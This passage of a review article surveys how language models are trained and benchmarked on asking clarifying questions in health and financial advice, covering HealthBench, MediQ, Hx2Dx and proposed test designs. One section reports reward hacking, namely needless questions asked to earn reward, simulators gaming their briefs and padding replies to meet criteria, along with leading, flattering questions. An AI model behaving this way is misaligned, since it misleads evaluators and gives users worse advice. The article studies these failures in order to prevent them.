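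*Enhancing the Medical Context-Awareness Ability of LLMs via Multifaceted Self-Refinement Learning* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method called MuSeR, in which a model criticises its own answers. A language model wrote 100,000 health questions, varying details such as who was asking, where they lived and how much they left out. The model in training answered each question, then reviewed its answer for missing information, for tone and level of detail, and for safety. For example, it might note that it should ask about the patient's current medicines. It then rewrote the answer to follow its notes, and the researchers trained it on the rewritten versions.

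Training raised Qwen3-32B's score from 46.1% to 63.8% on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. More than half of the gain came from an earlier training step, in which the model learned from a stronger model's answers. Its score for context awareness rose by 19.4 points, but its score for communication fell, probably because its replies became longer.

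In one case, a parent wrote a garbled note about a 13-year-old's vaccinations and a mild rash. OpenAI's o3 assumed that a vaccine had caused the rash. The MuSeR model gave a quick answer about the next dose, then asked how long the rash had lasted and explained why that mattered. Answering before asking suits users who want an answer straight away. But MuSeR has no simulated user, so the model gets no feedback on whether anyone replies or whether the reply changes the advice.

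In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash on whole medical consultations of up to 60 messages. The reward covered the diagnosis, the treatment plan, communication and several other skills, with penalties for unsafe behaviour. Some simulated patients were difficult on purpose. One had swollen lips and believed she was having an allergic reaction. She said she took "a blood pressure pill" and named it only if the assistant asked directly. The name matters because some blood pressure medicines can cause this kind of swelling.

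With difficult patients, the share of good diagnoses rose from 81% to 88%, and the model missed 31% fewer warning signs. Clinicians compared the trained and original models on 97 cases without knowing which was which, and thought the trained one gathered information more completely in 91% of them. This is the strongest evidence here that training can improve questions about a person's health. But the patients were simulated, and Liévin and colleagues say tests with real ones are necessary.

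In *Grounded in Reality*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 1,600 real conversations between pharmacists and patients instead of using simulated patients. At each point in a conversation, a separate language model lists what the pharmacist went on to find out. The model being trained is rewarded for asking about something on the list, but only if it also correctly decides whether to continue or stop. After training, it stopped at the right time in over 92% of cases. Alibaba then deployed a model trained this way in a large online medical service, where it outperformed human experts by the company's own measures. The method assumes that the pharmacists asked the right questions, so the model will also copy their habits and omissions.

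### How training can go wrong

Rewarding a model for asking can teach it to ask just to earn the reward, as with the needless questions after AskBench training. AskBench also gives the highest score to a message that covers every missing detail at once, which may encourage long, multi-part questions that people answer badly. When Li and colleagues removed the bonus tied to when the model asked, about twice as many of its attempts to clarify failed. Often it asked a question and then answered it itself, or restated the request.

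Training can also teach a model to follow a script, asking every user the same questions. Wei and colleagues noticed that pharmacists often ask about pregnancy before recommending a medicine. A model rewarded for asking this in every conversation could learn to ask everyone, so Wei and colleagues removed such general questions from the training lists. But pregnancy makes some medicines dangerous, so it would be better to reward the question when the medicine under discussion is risky in pregnancy and the patient could be pregnant. Fixed scripts also do badly on ordinary requests. A prompt that made Qwen ask before every answer lowered its score on PACIFIC from 0.312 to 0.177.

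Simulated users tend to be more forthcoming than real people. In AskBench and CIGAsk, they have the missing fact and provide it whenever the model asks clearly, so a model trained with them may learn to rely on questions that real users won't answer. ResidencyRL counters this with reluctant simulated patients, and M R and colleagues trained with simulated users who sometimes stop responding.

Other researchers are training the simulated users themselves. *MIMESIS* (2026) starts from real conversations and teaches a model to write the person's next message. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a simulator when a judge can't tell its messages from the real user's. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) warns that a simulator can easily exploit a reward for mentioning everything in its brief, and some simulators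 repeat the brief word for word. If a simulated saver gives her whole profile in her first message, the assistant has nothing left to ask.

An assistant rewarded for how much users enjoy its questions may instead learn to ask leading ones, such as "What excites you most about trading?" People in Cheng and colleagues' experiment gave higher ratings to an AI that endorsed what they had done. CollabLLM's reward includes a rating for engagement, so it could in principle encourage leading questions. In its user study, though, one participant criticised the original model because it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", while another praised CollabLLM for "making you think of things you never thought of". The participants were writing blog posts and personal statements, so they had less reason to resent an unwelcome question than someone who has already decided to quit his job.

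## How can it be tested whether a model asks well?

An assistant that asks well recognizes when a needed fact is missing, asks a question that will elicit it, uses the reply, and answers at once when nothing is missing. A single score may not show which of these skills failed. Suppose an assistant tells a saver who is buying a house in March to put her $20,000 into shares. It may have failed to recognize that it needed to know when she would use the money, asked about her age instead, or asked the right question and failed to use her answer. Each of these faults needs a different remedy. A test also needs to include requests that are already complete, because otherwise an assistant that questions everybody would score very well.

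### HealthBench

*HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) calls OpenAI's HealthBench the most widely used health benchmark. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) explains that each conversation ends with a user's message, and the model writes the next reply. Physicians wrote the criteria for grading the reply and made each one worth between −10 and +10 points. A language model usually decides which criteria the reply meets.

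In one conversation, a patient with haemophilia is still bleeding into a joint after treatment, and their blood pressure is falling. Ravichandran and colleagues marked one reply like this:

| Criterion | Worth | Points given |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first sentence or two | +10 | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | +7 |
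| Recommends a specific dose of clotting factor | +8 | 0 |

A reply's score is the sum of its points divided by the total positive points available, so this reply gets −3 out of 25, or −0.12. A model's overall score is its average across conversations, with a negative average counted as zero.

HealthBench tests whether a model asks through one of its seven themes, context seeking, and one of its five axes, context awareness. The theme groups conversations in which the user has left out something important. The axis groups grading criteria on whether the reply suits the user's role, region and earlier messages, and whether the model asks when it needs to. A reply to a context-seeking conversation can also earn points for accuracy or clear writing, so a good score on the theme doesn't prove that the model asked anything.

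Some criteria reward answering without unnecessary questions. When a user reports that a tuberculosis patient's oxygen level is falling, a reply earns 5 points for being relevant and not seeking unnecessary context. When another user demands the cause of a headache and refuses to give any more information, the listed criteria reward an answer that is suitably uncertain or conditional and recommends professional advice.

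Early scores on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, were low. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 19% and Grok 3 23%. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.0% on the full HealthBench and 31.4% on HealthBench Hard, after an adjustment for length. Those are overall scores. *MedPsy* (2026) gives a more recent breakdown by theme and axis, but only for small models whose weights anyone can download.

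| Model, on HealthBench Hard | Context-seeking conversations | Context-awareness criteria | Communication criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedPsy-4B | 63.3% | 50.7% | 71.3% |
| MedGemma-27B | 42.0% | 23.0% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.0% | 25.4% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 32.0% | 9.5% | 66.7% |

All four models write clearly but are much worse at taking context into account. MedGemma and Qwen3-4B score far higher on the context-seeking theme than on the context-awareness axis, so much of their theme score probably comes from criteria that don't measure context awareness.

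Long replies can meet more criteria, which puts a model that sends one short question at a disadvantage. OpenAI therefore subtracts about 3 points on the full test for every 500 characters above 2,000, and adds points for shorter replies. The adjustment can change the ranking. In the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), a medical model that wrote about 4,100 characters per reply ranked above GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on the hard set before the adjustment and below both after it.

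In HealthBench, the model writes only one reply to a fixed conversation, which may include several earlier messages. The test can give credit for a question, but it can't show whether the user would answer it or whether the model would use the answer to give good advice.

### Tests with a patient who answers

*MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) turns medical exam questions into conversations. The model starts with a multiple-choice question and the patient's age, sex and main complaint. At each turn, it either asks the patient a question or commits to an answer. Another language model plays the patient and replies by selecting facts from the full record.

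Simply telling models that they could ask questions lowered their accuracy by an average of 11.3%, in relative terms, compared with making them answer immediately from the same opening facts. GPT-3.5 got 55.8% right with the full record, 45.6% with the opening facts alone, and 42.2% when it could ask questions. In most cases the models asked nothing, and when they did ask, they often repeated themselves or asked for facts that the record didn't contain. GPT-4, however, did better when it could ask.

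Even GPT-3.5's questions had some value. When Li and colleagues removed the repeated questions and rewrote the patient's replies as a paragraph, accuracy rose by 5.7 points, to slightly above the level with no questions. The model had collected useful facts but had trouble using them when they were spread through a conversation. The best system in the study had the model explain and rate its confidence several times before each decision to ask or answer. It closed about half of the accuracy gap between having only the opening facts and having the full record.

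Later studies only partly support the finding that asking makes results worse. *MedClarify* (2026) hid parts of patients' records and found that ordinary follow-up questions improved diagnoses a little. Questions selected for the information they were likely to provide improved them more.

Newer models still lose a lot of accuracy when they have to collect the facts themselves. The drop was 13 to 39 percentage points in *MedRoundsQA* (2026). *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) found drops of 25 to 37 points in seven models, using 1,000 real cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model started with a one-sentence referral and had up to 50 turns to question the patient and order tests. Both studies compared collecting the facts with having them all at the start, so they don't show that asking is worse than answering immediately. The complete *Hx2Dx* cases also included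 test results that no patient could have supplied and that may point directly to the diagnosis.

### Separating good questions from good use of the answers

Ravenda and colleagues then gave every model the questions, replies and test results that GLM 5.3 Flash, the most successful model in conversation, had collected, so each model only had to make the diagnosis. The table shows how often four of the models were at least partly right.

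| Model | With its own questions | With GLM's questions | With the whole case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 54.4% | 54.4% | 79.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 47.4% | 56.3% | 83.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 38.5% | 52.2% | 74.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 23.6% | 48.0% | 57.9% |

Llama 4 Scout's accuracy doubled when it was given the whole case, so its main weakness was collecting the facts. GPT-6 Luna was the best of the seven models when it had the whole case but only third when it had to ask. Someone who relied on a test that supplies every fact would therefore have chosen the wrong model for a job that involves questioning people. *ALFA* (2025) also isolates the questions, but does so by changing only the model that writes them. It runs *MediQ* with one fixed model deciding when to ask and what to answer.

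The number of facts a model collects is a poor measure of how well it asks. In *MedRoundsQA*, Kimi-K2.5 filled 14% of the fields in the patient's record but had the best accuracy, at 42%. HuatuoGPT filled 37% of the fields and had an accuracy of 36%. A checklist of hidden details, like the one in AskBench, would rank HuatuoGPT above Kimi-K2.5.

Reduced uncertainty can also be a misleading sign of a good question. *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction* (2026) gives the example of a patient with a cough who has viral pharyngitis, a throat infection. The model became more certain after asking about pain, but it still ranked the wrong diagnosis first. Asking about sweating barely changed its uncertainty but moved the right diagnosis to the top. A test should therefore score the advice that follows a question as well as the question itself.

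### Testing whether a model knows when to stop

To test whether models refrain from unnecessary questions, *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) showed three models 50 invented patients with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the available facts. The models didn't know how much was hidden. They could diagnose the patient, ask for one more fact or pass the case to a clinician. When all the available facts were shown, Qwen 3.8 27B still asked for another in 50% of cases, Gemini 3.7 Flash in 6% and GPT-5.6 Terra in 2%.

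Qwen's high rate of asking looks needless, but the complete set of facts may not have been enough for a safe diagnosis in every case. Yang and Wu had no expert judgements of when asking was right, so they describe how the models behaved without saying which behaved best.

They also replaced the fact Qwen had asked for with a random one. Qwen gave a diagnosis in 68% of cases when it got the fact it had asked for and 57% when it got a random one, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Its diagnoses were no more accurate with the requested fact (65% correct, compared with 67%). A test that counted only how often the model gave a diagnosis would have made its questions look more useful than they were.

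*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) combines missed and needless questions in one scale. The rubric covers many kinds of medical case, and one part scores "targeted information seeking" from 1 to 5. Before anyone marks a reply, the test's writers list which facts are essential and which are useful. A model that misses an essential fact can score no more than 2, however many other good questions it asks. To score 5, a model must also avoid unnecessary questions.

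Two of their rules would improve almost any test of asking. The list of essential facts depends on what could have been known at the time, so a marker can't mark the model down for failing to guess a hidden diagnosis. And if the model asks properly but the simulated patient wrongly withholds the answer, the marker records a fault in the simulation. The penalty for needless questions is mild, though, since a model that asks a few may still score 4. Nobody has yet tested whether different markers would give the same scores.

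In *WILDSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) use "information-seeking" to describe users looking for information, not models asking users questions. They labelled 3,077 real requests and used them to classify 1.8 million more. Users sought information in about 40% of the messages, and 37% of those messages were on sensitive subjects such as health, money and law.

They also checked single replies from three models for faults such as flattery, missing disclaimers and advice that could harm vulnerable people. About 9% of replies handled vulnerable people badly. A reply can pass these checks by giving a suitable warning without asking anything, so the results don't show whether models ask. The collection would be more useful as a source of realistic requests for a test of whether they do.

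### How the stakes change the ranking

Even if evaluators know exactly when a model should have asked, they must still decide how much a missed question matters compared with a needless one. Suppose that 40 of 100 requests need a question. Model A asks every time. Model B asks 30 times, including on 28 of the requests that need a question, so it misses 12 and asks 2 needless questions. Model C never asks. A needless question adds 1 penalty point, and a missed one adds either 10 or 3.

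| Model | Right about whether to ask | Missed questions | Needless questions | Total if a miss costs 10 | Total if a miss costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, always asks | 40% | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B, asks selectively | 86% | 12 | 2 | 122 | 38 |
| C, never asks | 60% | 40 | 0 | 400 | 120 |

Lower totals are better. Model B has by far the best judgement, but Model A does less damage if the penalty for a miss is 10. Their totals are equal when the penalty for a miss is about 4.8 times that for a needless question. Model C is right more often than Model A but has the worst total under either penalty, so the percentage of right decisions is a bad way to rank models when some mistakes are more harmful than others.

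A developer should therefore publish missed and needless questions separately for each level of stakes. A company that builds a film guide could then choose Model B, and one that builds a medicines adviser could choose Model A or, better, adjust Model B to ask more readily. The example assumes that the sixtieth needless question is no worse than the first. Real users would probably start to ignore Model A's questions or leave, so its results would be worse than they are here.

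### A test for consequential advice

Most of these tests are medical and usually require a diagnosis, which doesn't depend on what the patient wants. A test of consequential advice also has to cover goals, money and risk. It could start with pairs of simulated users who send the same message but need different answers. For example, two people write, "I have $20,000 in savings. Should I put it in an index fund?" One is buying a house in March, and the other is saving for retirement in thirty years. The assistant gets credit only if it advises both correctly, so an assistant that recommends the fund to everybody gets none, even though it is right for half of them.

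The score should depend on whether the user ends up with a recommendation that fits their circumstances, so that the test doesn't reward asking questions for its own sake. If the assistant gives a conditional answer and each simulated user can pick the right case, it has succeeded without asking.

Running each pair under several conditions would show which skill is weak.

| What the assistant gets | What the result shows |
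|---|---|
| The message, with no chance to ask | The score that asking has to beat |
| The message, with a chance to ask | How it does in normal use |
| The same, plus a hint that something is missing | Whether it had failed to notice the gap |
| The message and the replies a stronger assistant obtained | Whether it can use good answers |
| The message and the full profile | The best it could do if it knew everything |

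Other items would check that the assistant knows when to hold back:

- **Complete requests.** The same saver mentions in her first message that she has no debts, has an emergency fund and won't need the money for thirty years. Another asks which of two otherwise identical savings accounts to choose, when one pays 4% and the other 3%. These requests should resemble the incomplete ones in length and subject, or a model could learn to tell them apart by their style.
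- **Refusals.** A user replies, "I'd rather not say." The assistant passes if it gives a useful conditional answer and fails if it keeps asking or gives up.
- **Wrong answers.** A user says she has no plans for the money, although she mentioned earlier that she completes on a flat in March. The assistant should notice the conflict. If nothing gives the mistake away, it can at least state its assumption so that she can correct it.
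- **Emergencies.** A user's father has crushing chest pain. Any question that comes before the instruction to call an ambulance is a failure.

The judges of the final advice should see the user's full profile, as the judge did in Kempermann and colleagues' experiment. But a judge who knows that a user takes a blood thinner may find the right question more obvious than the user's message made it. So experts should decide in advance, from the message alone, which facts the assistant ought to ask about.

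A test needs extra cases of rare dangers. If one saver in a hundred is dealing with a scammer, a random sample of 500 savers would include only about five such savers, too few to compare two assistants. Testers could include 100 of them and give each one less weight when estimating average performance.

A smaller group of real people should try the same assistants. Researchers could measure how many people answer the assistant's questions, how many leave the conversation, and how often those who answer then accept faulty advice unchanged.

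### What could still go wrong

**Simulated users may not behave like people.** When Li and colleagues let the simulated patient answer freely, the record supported only 56% of its statements. Making it select facts from the record raised this to 89%. Ravenda and colleagues had their simulated patient answer only what the model asked. Real patients often volunteer information, so models may have lost some accuracy in that test because the simulated patient didn't. Real people also forget, ramble and misunderstand questions, which could make the task harder.

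Simulations and real use can give different results. GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, but OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the model with real users. The simulated users were deliberately difficult, so the two results don't necessarily conflict, and OpenAI is still investigating the difference.

**Model judges differ in how strict they are.** Flathers and colleagues had three judges from different companies score 20 models on 610 mental health conversations from HealthBench. The judges ranked the models in nearly the same order, but the most lenient scored them about 12 points higher than the strictest. In *MedPsy*, the same model scored 77%, 71% or 58% depending on the judge. These judges are therefore better for comparing models within one test than for deciding whether a model is good enough to release.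 The judge that Ceron and colleagues used also missed faults, finding only 75% of those that people had marked.

**Experts disagree about the right answer.** Rao and Daumé's experts often chose different clarifying questions as the best. A test could accept any question that most of the experts consider reasonable and record their votes. A test limited to points on which all the experts agree could be too easy. OpenAI's recent models all score about 95% on HealthBench Consensus, which uses criteria that physicians have agreed on, so it hardly separates them.

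**Nobody has measured what happens to users afterwards.** Flathers and colleagues warn that HealthBench scores are not evidence that a model is safe or effective for mental health support. *How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?* (Mirhosseini and Sefidgar, 2026) examined tasks from eight tests, including HealthBench, that involve people's own health data, and found that these tasks concentrated on analysing data and neglected other stages, such as deciding what to track.

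A developer could fill part of this gap by randomly giving consenting users an assistant that asks more or one that asks less, then contacting them a few months later. Savers could report whether they had to sell an investment early because they needed the money, and patients whether they had to stop a treatment because of another medicine they were taking. Serious harm is uncommon, so the trial would need many participants, but several companies already have hundreds of millions of users.
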